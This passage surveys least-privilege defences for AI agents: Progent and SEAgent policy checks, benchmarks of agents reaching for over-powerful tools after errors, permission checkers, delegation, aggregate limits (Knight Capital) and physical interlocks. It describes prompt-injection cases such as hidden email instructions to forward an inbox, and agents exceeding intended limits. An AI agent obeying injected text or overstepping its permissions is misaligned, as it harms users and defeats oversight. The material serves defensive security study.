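Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules like these. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match patterns in text, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". Most of the payment rule would look roughly like this:

```
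allow pay_supplier
when payee = "supplier's account on file"
 and amount <= 1840
 and invoice = "2291"
```

When the agent makes a call, Progent proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one of them applies.
3. It tests the "allow" rules and lets the call through if one of them applies.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

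After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. The check does not use a language model, so nothing written in an email can change its result for a given call.

Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of a call. They include no clock or counter, so other software would have to delete the payment rule after one use or on 30 June.

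A language model writes the rules for each task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting on Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the attempt fails, and the agent then posts the summary.

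The danger is that a hidden instruction might trick the model into proposing a rule that helps the attacker. Progent therefore compares every new set of rules with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be all the calls that rule set *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Narrowings take effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, makes the comparison, so a model can't disguise an expansion as a narrowing. This supplies the premise that the reachable-set argument needed, because the set of permitted calls cannot grow unless someone approves. In one set of tests, only 6 percent of changes were expansions.

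Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent on the Agent Security Bench. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

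In these tests Progent approved every expansion of the rules automatically, as a careless user might. In variations on AgentDojo, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded when the initial rules were never updated, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow transfers without restricting the recipient, so most users may not do as well.

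A rival defence removed tools that the task didn't need but didn't restrict the arguments passed to the remaining tools. It let through more attacks and prevented more useful work, because it could only block a tool or leave it fully open. This is good evidence for restricting arguments.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that has long been superseded. Newer models are less likely to follow hidden instructions. Without any defence, only 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, which has also been superseded, and Progent reduced this to 0.5 percent.

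Progent cannot control clicks on a screen. It also doesn't stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as persuading an agent to book the attacker's hotel when several hotels would fit the user's request. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their tests.

### Whether models choose the weaker tool

Narrow rules take effort to write, and they would matter less if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) used a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether they do.

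Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. In one scenario, the task is to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and log. The powerful ones bypass the checks and log, for instance by writing directly to the database. Every tool can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a powerful one. But the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a message that the service is unavailable. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try.

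Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, at 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

Errors from ordinary tools caused much of the reliance on powerful ones. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. In 13 scenarios it turned to one after trying a single ordinary tool, and in 35 it did so after trying two. A model that behaves well in a demonstration where everything works may therefore behave worse when, for example, a bank's server is unreliable.

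Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from making over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to a small Qwen model, its score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Refusing harmful requests is evidently a different skill from carrying out acceptable ones with modest privileges. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27.0 percent of scenarios afterwards, but this was down from 64.9 percent, and the model lost little general ability.

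### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

Perhaps the agents overreached because nobody had told them which tools were powerful. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running all 544 scenarios on eight models. In some runs they labelled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In others they instructed the agent to use the minimum permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same level first. Some runs had both the labels and the instructions.

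| Model | Powerful tool too early: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Task done without a powerful tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
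| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels reduced early use of powerful tools by every model except Claude, which almost never used them early even without the labels. Labels that instead gave each tool's typical response time produced no reduction, so the effect depended on the labels' content.

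However, the measure in the first four columns is too lenient. It doesn't count an agent's use of a powerful tool after each ordinary tool has failed once, even though every ordinary tool in the benchmark works on the second attempt. With no help, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0 percent of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3 percent. The original ToolPrivBench results have the same weakness, so they probably understate how often agents use more power than they need.

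For most models, labels alone delayed the use of the powerful tool but did not prevent it. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

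Claude, by contrast, had a low completion rate because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, but for a payment it may be what the manager wants. Llama often called tools that didn't exist, and did so more often with labels, so part of its apparent restraint was a failure to do the work.

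Even with both kinds of help, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforced limits but not a substitute for them.

The other October paper, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal for "elastic" least privilege, goes further by charging the agent for the access it holds. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and pays from a budget to borrow others for limited periods. It sees the price of each option in advance and can return access early to spend less. In the worked example, an agent fixing a failing build reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access for six minutes, which brings the combined rate to 14 units a minute, and returns both. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 for taking both kinds of access for 20 minutes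 from the start.

These figures come from an illustrative simulation. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents respond to prices. They acknowledge that agents may ignore the prices or save money by neglecting the task, so separate software would enforce the budget whatever the agent does.

### Telling the agent its limits

Newer versions have replaced several of the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, so the exact rates are out of date. But the problem persisted in the next generation. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark that found substantial over-privilege among ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

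The evidence is more encouraging for agents that are told exactly what they may act on. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding products in November 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max as the agents. In each product, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's commands. The tasks were routine maintenance, and the requests were often vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

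The checking models approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. A stronger checker didn't solve this. In OpenAI's Codex, the standard checker missed 77 of 84 such actions when the researchers resubmitted them, and a stronger one missed 82. The main reason was that 132 of the 143 excessive actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so even a more capable checker could not reliably infer those rules.

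The researchers then added a sentence to each request specifying the permitted environment, owner and component. The checkers now missed only 8 to 26 percent of the same excessive actions, and they blocked fewer legitimate ones. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the command lacked the facts needed to apply the rule. For example, a command to cancel a job by its number doesn't show whose job it is. In other cases, Codex's checker classified an action as unauthorized but approved it anyway because it rated the likely damage as small.

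The agents themselves improved even more, proposing no actions outside the limits in 384 new runs with the added sentence. So current models may be much better at obeying a precise limit than at guessing an unstated one. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, and limits written by a busy manager may not be. The runs also included no attacker trying to mislead the agent.

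The manager should therefore put the payment rule in both the assistant's instructions and the program that forwards payments. The instructions will probably prevent most mistaken requests, and the program can refuse the rest.

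## Combinations, totals and duration

The rule for invoice 2291 limits only that payment, not the next one or what the assistant may do with a file it read a minute earlier. Some harm arises only when two permitted actions are combined or many small ones add up, and checking each action separately will not detect it.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Suppose the manager lets the assistant read the payroll file so that it can answer operators' questions about their overtime, and send email so that it can reply quickly to suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the assistant to email everyone's salary to a chemical supplier. Rules that check each call by its own arguments, as Progent's do, would allow both calls because the file and the recipient are both permitted.

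Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* contains a short proof that this can happen however carefully someone checks the parts. Its model consists of a list of capabilities (abilities, tools and services) and a list of rules. A rule *S* → *T* means that whoever has every capability in *S* also gets every capability in *T*. The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is *A* plus every capability gained by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

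The proof needs only three elements. Let *r* be reading the payroll, *m* emailing outsiders, and *f* the forbidden result, outsiders getting the payroll. The only rule is {*r*, *m*} → {*f*}. Then:

- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, which is safe.
- cl({*m*}) = {*m*}, which is safe.
- cl({*r*, *m*}) = {*r*, *m*, *f*}, which is not.

Two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together only if some rule requires more than one capability at once. If every rule had a single prerequisite, each new capability would trace back to one starting capability in one of the sets, so the combined set would also be safe. A diagram with arrows from one permission to the next won't show this risk unless it includes a box for the combination.

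The toy model of the assistant's payments had the same property, since "add" and "transfer" were each harmless alone. This doesn't contradict the reachable-set argument, because merging two safe sets of actions adds actions to each.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and computer scientists already knew the underlying mathematics. But a manager who approves functions one at a time, or who buys two assistants that each passed a safety test, still has to check the combination. Checking a given set is quick, since a program only has to apply the rules until they produce nothing new.

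The paper also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set is one of the *smallest* unsafe combinations. This is wrong by the paper's own definitions. A program can confirm that the set is unsafe, then check that removing any one element makes it safe. This takes one quick calculation per element. Listing all the smallest unsafe combinations can be hard, because there may be so many. If a harm needs 20 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each one, there are more than a million. The error doesn't affect the three-element proof.

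To find out how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools. In 42.6 percent, at least one step needed several others together. The share was 47.4 percent in one public collection and 36.5 percent in the other. The count includes joint requirements of any kind, most of them presumably harmless, such as a travel agent needing both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. It therefore doesn't measure how many tasks are dangerous. The figure also rests largely on an automatic labelling rule, and a planned repetition on two further collections had produced no results when the paper appeared in March 2026. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a California company, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in the conclusion that such checks are necessary.

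The model's main weakness is that somebody has to write the rules. If the manager hasn't thought of the payroll leak, the list won't contain {*r*, *m*} → {*f*}, and the calculation will classify the combination as safe.

### The confused deputy

Some dangerous combinations involve the authority of two people rather than two tools. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, which translates programs into instructions the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. A customer could also name a file to receive debugging output.

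The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to that file. The compiler did, but for a different purpose, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't refuse all file names in its own directory, because a customer might have a legitimate file there. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating every time somebody created one. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

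Hardy's remedy is to stop separating the name of a thing from the permission to use it. A customer who wants output in a certain file hands the compiler an unforgeable reference that both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write there. Customers can't hand over a reference they don't have, so the billing file is out of reach. (Security engineers call these references "capabilities", which has nothing to do with what a system is able to do.)

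An AI agent is in a worse position than the compiler because its language model receives the manager's request and a stranger's email as parts of the same text, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate input. The finance agent that pays an invoice because someone planted a sentence in a mailbox is this kind of confused deputy. The rule for invoice 2291 works much like one of Hardy's references, because it comes from the manager's order and joins one account to the permission to pay it. An email can prompt the assistant to use the rule but can't change where the money goes. Surapani and colleagues found some agent systems that pass each other narrow references like this, but none that does so all the way from the user to the final tool.

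### Authority that widens as agents delegate

When one agent hands work to another, authority can grow without anybody deciding that it should, as it did when the finance agent received a request without the read-only limit. To prevent this, the permissions must shrink or stay the same at every handover. If *P<sub>k</sub>* is what the *k*th agent in the chain may do, the condition is

*P*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ⊆ *P<sub>k</sub>*.

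Engineers have built tokens that enforce this. Any holder can add a restriction to a token, such as a deadline or a named recipient, but nobody can remove one.

Most agents don't narrow the user's permissions when they delegate a task to another agent. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents calls another under permissions attached to its role, rather than a narrowed version of what the user delegated. The problem is harder between companies, because the receiving system may not be able to tell whether one task description is narrower than the previous one. "Check this invoice" could permit a single database query at one company and a call to the supplier at another.

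Narrowing authority at every step also doesn't limit the total. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorizes up to $1,500 for a flight, and an agent passes the booking to a second agent, which must not exceed that sum. If the first agent instead passed the job to three agents, each with a limit of $1,500, none would have more authority than the agent above it, but together they could spend $4,500. To stay within a total limit, agents have to divide a budget or draw on a shared one.

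One agent can also influence another without formally delegating anything. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting an agent's own permissions together with those of every agent it can influence. Two agents are linked if one can write where the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions because even a reply to a request may contain instructions. By this measure, an assistant that may only add notes to the utility's maintenance log also counts as having the permissions of a scheduling agent that reads the log and sends out crews.

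The approach is deliberately pessimistic. If all of an office's agents share a chat channel, it treats each one as able to do almost everything the others can. Parisel therefore lets an organization ignore links whose potential effects fall below a threshold the organization chooses. The theory has not been tested with measurements, so it doesn't show how many real links matter. But it does identify agents that an ordinary permissions review easily misses, such as one that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

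### Following the information

The manager could prevent the payroll leak by never letting one assistant both read private files and send email, but that would rule out much office work. *Information-flow rules* are more selective. Software labels data by its origin and sensitivity, tracks it through each step, and blocks an action only if data barred from that action could have reached it.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a system of this kind called SEAgent. It works as follows:

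1. Before the agents start, somebody labels every tool. The labels record, for instance, whether a tool returns unchecked text from outside, whether it returns personal data, and how much damage its actions could do.
2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph, adding an arrow whenever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database.
3. Before each tool call, SEAgent looks for a forbidden path in the graph that ends at that tool. If there is one, it blocks the call or asks the user.

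One of its rules blocks any change of moderate or high sensitivity once unchecked text from outside has reached the agent. Another blocks email once the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Under the second rule, the water utility's assistant could keep both its permissions and still email suppliers, but not after opening the payroll in the same task.

Neither rule depends on recognizing a malicious message. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with the example of a user who asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The software refuses to look up the salary, however innocent the wording, because the task included only reading the calendar and the request came from untrusted text.

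On AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office tasks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, 39.1 percent of attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. The share ranged from 10 percent for travel tasks to 84 percent for Slack tasks. With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded. Ji and colleagues also tested a confused deputy attack, in which a search agent with hidden instructions asked a smart-lock agent to open a front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the path to the lock began at an unverified agent. This was only a case study, because they knew of no large benchmark for such attacks.

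The perfect score is not very surprising, because a rule that forbids every important action after contact with outside text will stop attacks that arrive in outside text, as long as the labels are right. The amount of legitimate work that also fails matters more, and Ji and colleagues measured it on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and only two on longer tasks, or about 5 percent. Both occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. In a version of the test that used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy fell from 73 to 68 percent overall, and from 74 to 50 percent on tasks with two tools.

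SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's working memory after each request because labels spread. Otherwise, one web search could make everything after it suspect and leave the agent able to do little. SEAgent therefore needs the memory component to bring back old items that a later request depends on, along with a record of where they came from.

SEAgent's default is also a weakness, because it allows any call that no rule forbids. A rule that names only the email tool, for example, does not stop the same data from leaving in a web address. Progent instead blocks any call that no rule allows.

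CaMeL, an earlier system from 2025, separates instructions from data by using two language models. As Ji and colleagues describe it, one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. The other processes outside text but can't change the plan, so a hidden instruction can't add a step. They found that an attacker could still change the data used in a planned step. In one case, a homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message. CaMeL read the message and granted access as planned, but it granted access to the attacker.

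The homeowner had told the agent to rely on the message, so it is hard to say what a better system should have done. SEAgent's rule about outside text would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped a legitimate request of the same kind. The utility has the same problem, because nearly all its invoices arrive by email and a strict rule against paying after reading outside text would block them. It can avoid this by trusting the email only for the invoice number and taking everything else from its own records, as the rule for invoice 2291 does.

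### Limits on totals

Controlling the flow of information doesn't limit how often the assistant can take a permitted action. If the manager caps each payment at £2,000, the assistant can still send £1 million in a day by making 500 payments. An *aggregate limit* caps the total effect of many actions.

| Limit added to the £2,000 cap | Example | Most that can leave the account |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | £1 million a day at 500 payments a day |
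| Duration | Permission ends after 5 days | £5 million at the same pace |
| Rate | £10,000 in any 24 hours | £10,000 a day, indefinitely |
| Rate and duration | Both of the above | £50,000 |
| Number of uses | 20 payments | £40,000 |
| Total | £30,000 | £30,000 |

Let *c* be the cap on each payment, *N* the number of payments allowed, *r* the most that can be paid out in a day, *D* the number of days and *T* the cap on the total. If all these limits are in force, the loss can't exceed the smallest of *T*, *N* × *c* and *r* × *D*.

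A rate cap also gives people time to catch a fault. If the manager checks the account every evening, a limit of £10,000 in 24 hours means a fault can cost about £10,000 before anybody notices. Without a rate cap, it could cost the whole total in the first minute.

These limits are simple to state but easy to get wrong in software:

- *When the count resets.* If the daily limit starts afresh at midnight, the assistant can send £10,000 at 23:59 and another £10,000 two minutes later. Counting over any 24 hours avoids this.
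- *What the count includes.* If the program adds up only completed payments, two payments can each pass the check while the other is still on its way. It has to set the money aside before it sends either one.
- *What the count belongs to.* A limit on each copy of the assistant doubles when somebody starts a second copy. A limit on the bank account doesn't.

### Knight Capital

The best-documented failure of aggregate limits happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure, which occurred on 1 August 2012 and did not involve AI.

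One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once included a counter that added up the shares bought or sold, so that the function stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight's programmers had moved the counter elsewhere without testing the old function again. The new software used the same signal that had once switched the old function on.

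When the market opened, the eighth server began to process customers' orders without the counter, so it kept trading. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have made no difference. Knight had a limit on the price of individual orders, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

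Knight also had a limit on the total, a maximum of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed this figure in about a second. But nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so passing it had no effect. A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits, raised no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the large positions soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly work out where they came from.

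Knight's staff made the damage worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but these weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An automatic stop would not have required anyone to understand the fault first, but Knight had one only for some strategies of a single trading group.

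### The market access rule

An American regulation already required such limits when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted the *market access rule*, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges and treats single orders and totals separately. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance, counting everything together
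- mistaken orders, by rejecting those that exceed set prices or sizes, either one by one or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates.

The rule requires controls that "prevent" orders over a limit, so Knight's monitoring screen, which displayed trades after they had happened, did not satisfy it. The rule also calls for finer limits where appropriate, for instance by industry sector (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Every year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, by mistake, said only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

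Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The broker Matrix Executions (2022) describes a control of the kind Knight lacked. The control adds up the value of each client's orders over the day, rejects any order that would take the total past the limit, and resets the total overnight.

More than a decade later, some firms still get this wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2026 summary of failings from the industry body that oversees American brokers, mentions firms that rely on several separate controls without considering them together. It also mentions firms with weak procedures for changing limits during the day, including for making sure temporary increases end. The utility would face the same problem if a pump broke and the repair cost £12,000. The manager would raise the daily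 limit, and the increase would need its own expiry date.

The rule is a good model for AI agents in one respect, because it applies regardless of why an order is wrong. It works equally well against a forgotten function, a careless trader and a scheming AI system. But totals are easier to limit for orders than for many agents' actions, because every order has a price that software can add up.

### When a permission should end

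An expiry date limits how long a mistake can continue, but, as with access tokens, elapsed time is a poor guide to whether a task is finished. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call appropriate as the first step of a task may not be appropriate as the fiftieth.

In one proposed test case, a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but changes their mind after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even though the hour isn't up and the agent may have kept a copy of its credentials. The designers also have to decide what happens to a query that is already running at minute 45. Since an expiry time alone can't handle any of this, the database has to check with every request whether the permission is still valid, and the cancellation has to reach every agent the first one passed work to.

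A limit on the number of uses suits a one-off task such as paying an invoice, because the permission ends when the assistant has made the payment. Permission to monitor a tank's level has no natural last use, so it needs an expiry date and someone to decide whether to renew it.

### What nobody can undo

The same number of actions can do little or great harm, depending on whether people can reverse them. If the assistant mislabels 500 invoices, somebody can relabel them, but if it pays 500 by mistake, somebody has to ask the recipients to return the money.

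A reversible action needs a limit on how much can build up before a person looks at it, and the count can go down as mistakes are corrected. If the action is irreversible, the limit needs to apply before the action is taken, and the count should never go down. Surapani and colleagues note that even complete logs can't prevent an irreversible effect. They put external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases in the group that needs the strictest treatment.

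Some actions are easier to reverse than others, and reversing them can cost money. Knight could get rid of its unwanted positions, but the episode cost it about 7 percent of their value. Actions that are reversible on their own can also become irreversible in combination. Changing a supplier's account number in the utility's records takes seconds to undo, but once the assistant has paid the new account, correcting the record doesn't recover the money.

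The manager can often make an action reversible by adding a delay. The payment program can hold each payment until the next morning, the mail program can wait ten minutes before sending anything, and a "delete" command can move files to a folder that empties after 30 days. Mistakes are then easy to undo until the delay ends, provided that the assistant can't shorten it. The manager can't make the disclosure of information reversible in this way, because nobody can make the chemical company forget the salaries.

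### Why information is harder to add up than money

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements for controlling agents' access. The families did worst on the requirement called "aggregation bounds". Eight did nothing to meet it, and the other two, information-flow controls and records of where data came from, met it only partly. Every other requirement had at least one family rated better than "partial".

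Surapani and colleagues' finding concerns limits on what an agent can learn or reveal by combining data that it is allowed to use separately. Caps on spending have existed for decades, even if firms like Knight fail to connect them, but there is no equivalent cap for information.

For example, suppose the utility's assistant may report total pay only for groups of five or more people, to protect individuals' privacy. An operator asks what all eight operators earn together, and the answer is £280,000. The operator then asks about the seven who joined before May, and the answer is £246,000. Both answers follow the rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the newest operator earns £34,000.

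Database researchers have long studied leaks of this kind, and have remedies such as tracking past queries or adding random errors to the answers. Surapani and colleagues argue that these don't carry over directly to AI agents, because they assume a fixed set of data and statistical queries. An agent draws on emails, calendars and documents that keep changing, and combines them in ordinary language. To be useful, it has to draw conclusions that appear in none of them.

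Information-flow labels help only up to a point. They can record that an answer drew on the payroll and the staff list, but not how much it gives away about the newest operator. A proper limit would also depend on the task, since the accountant who prepares the tax return needs the very figure that the operator shouldn't have. Software would have to judge a whole sequence of requests against the purpose of the work, and Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that does this. (Something may exist outside their 89 sources, as they acknowledge.)

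For the payroll, the manager can avoid the problem by letting the assistant give each operator only their own hours and pay. That solution isn't available for an assistant whose job is to combine facts.

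## Bounds on machines: force, speed, place and energy

A gauge can measure the water in the utility's tank to the nearest centimetre, whereas nobody can yet measure how much an assistant's answers reveal about one operator's pay. Engineers have long used such physical measurements to limit machines, and many of their methods don't depend on trusting whatever gives the machine its orders. They developed these methods to guard against careless operators, broken wires and badly written software, and the methods also work when the orders come from an AI system.

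The manager needs one of these methods. The assistant may run the main pump at 40 to 80 percent of full speed, and this range is safe only if no series of speeds within it can overflow the tank. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and overflows when the water is above 5 metres. The pump moves 120 cubic metres an hour at full speed and proportionally less at lower speeds. At night the town draws only 20 cubic metres an hour, but the pump delivers 48 even at its lowest permitted speed. The water rises 28 centimetres an hour, so a tank at 4.5 metres overflows in less than two hours.

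### Limits in the hardware

The simplest solution is physical and needs no controller. If an overflow pipe near the rim can carry away more than 120 cubic metres an hour, the tank stays below its limit whatever speed the assistant picks. Similarly, a small motor caps the force a machine can exert and a fuse caps the current it can draw, and changing any of these limits takes a person with tools.

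A *hardwired interlock* is a switch in a machine's power circuit that lets the machine run only while some condition holds. A microwave oven has one on its door. At the utility, a float at 4.9 metres could open a switch and cut the pump's power, even if the assistant and the pump controller were both commanding full speed. Engineers usually design the circuit so that a cut wire also stops the machine.

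The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the standard example of the danger of omitting hardware interlocks. Its manufacturer left out the interlocks that an earlier model had and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The earlier model had one of the same software faults, but its interlocks prevented the overdose.

*The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) proposes applying the same principle to much more capable AI. If the power switches for an AI system's chips have no digital control, the software can't operate them directly, just as it can't operate the float switch. But a technician can bypass either switch with a short piece of wire, and the assistant might persuade the technician to do so. Tao acknowledges that AI's growing persuasive power makes complete control very hard to ensure.

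Robots that can handle objects add another difficulty. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove its own safeguards. A pump can't do this, and neither can a robot arm that can't reach its own control cabinet.

### Force, pressure and speed near people

A fence with an interlocked gate keeps most factory robots away from people. If people have to work closer to a robot, engineers can make it slow down or stop before anyone reaches it, or limit how hard it can hit them.

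The first method needs a minimum distance between person and robot. A simplified formula is

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + *b*,

where *v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed, *v*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's speed, *t*<sub>r</sub> is the time the robot takes to react, *t*<sub>s</sub> is the time it then takes to stop, and *b* is the distance it covers while braking. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and brakes for 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. It must then begin to stop when the person is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for errors in the sensors.

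If the robot may touch people, the limits apply to the contact itself. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. Both limits are needed because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons (roughly the weight of 10 kilograms) produces 25 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 4 square centimetres of padding, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre on a metal edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres.

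A force limit also implies a speed limit. In a collision, the energy of the moving robot goes into compressing the person's body, which behaves roughly like a spring. Let *F* be the largest permitted force, *k* the stiffness of that part of the body, and *μ* the combined effective mass, which is *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>) for a robot of moving mass *m*<sub>1</sub> and a body of mass *m*<sub>2</sub>. The energy of the collision must not exceed the energy that compresses the spring to force *F*:

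½*μv*² ≤ *F*²/2*k*, so *v* ≤ *F*/√(*μk*).

Suppose the limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the chest's stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the person. Then *μ* is 8 kilograms and the robot may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. The energy is about 1.6 joules, as much as an apple has after falling one metre. If the robot picks up a 20-kilogram load, the maximum speed falls to 0.43 metres per second, so the speed limit will be wrong if the safety system has the wrong figure for the load. A person trapped against a wall is a separate case with a lower force limit, because they can't recoil.

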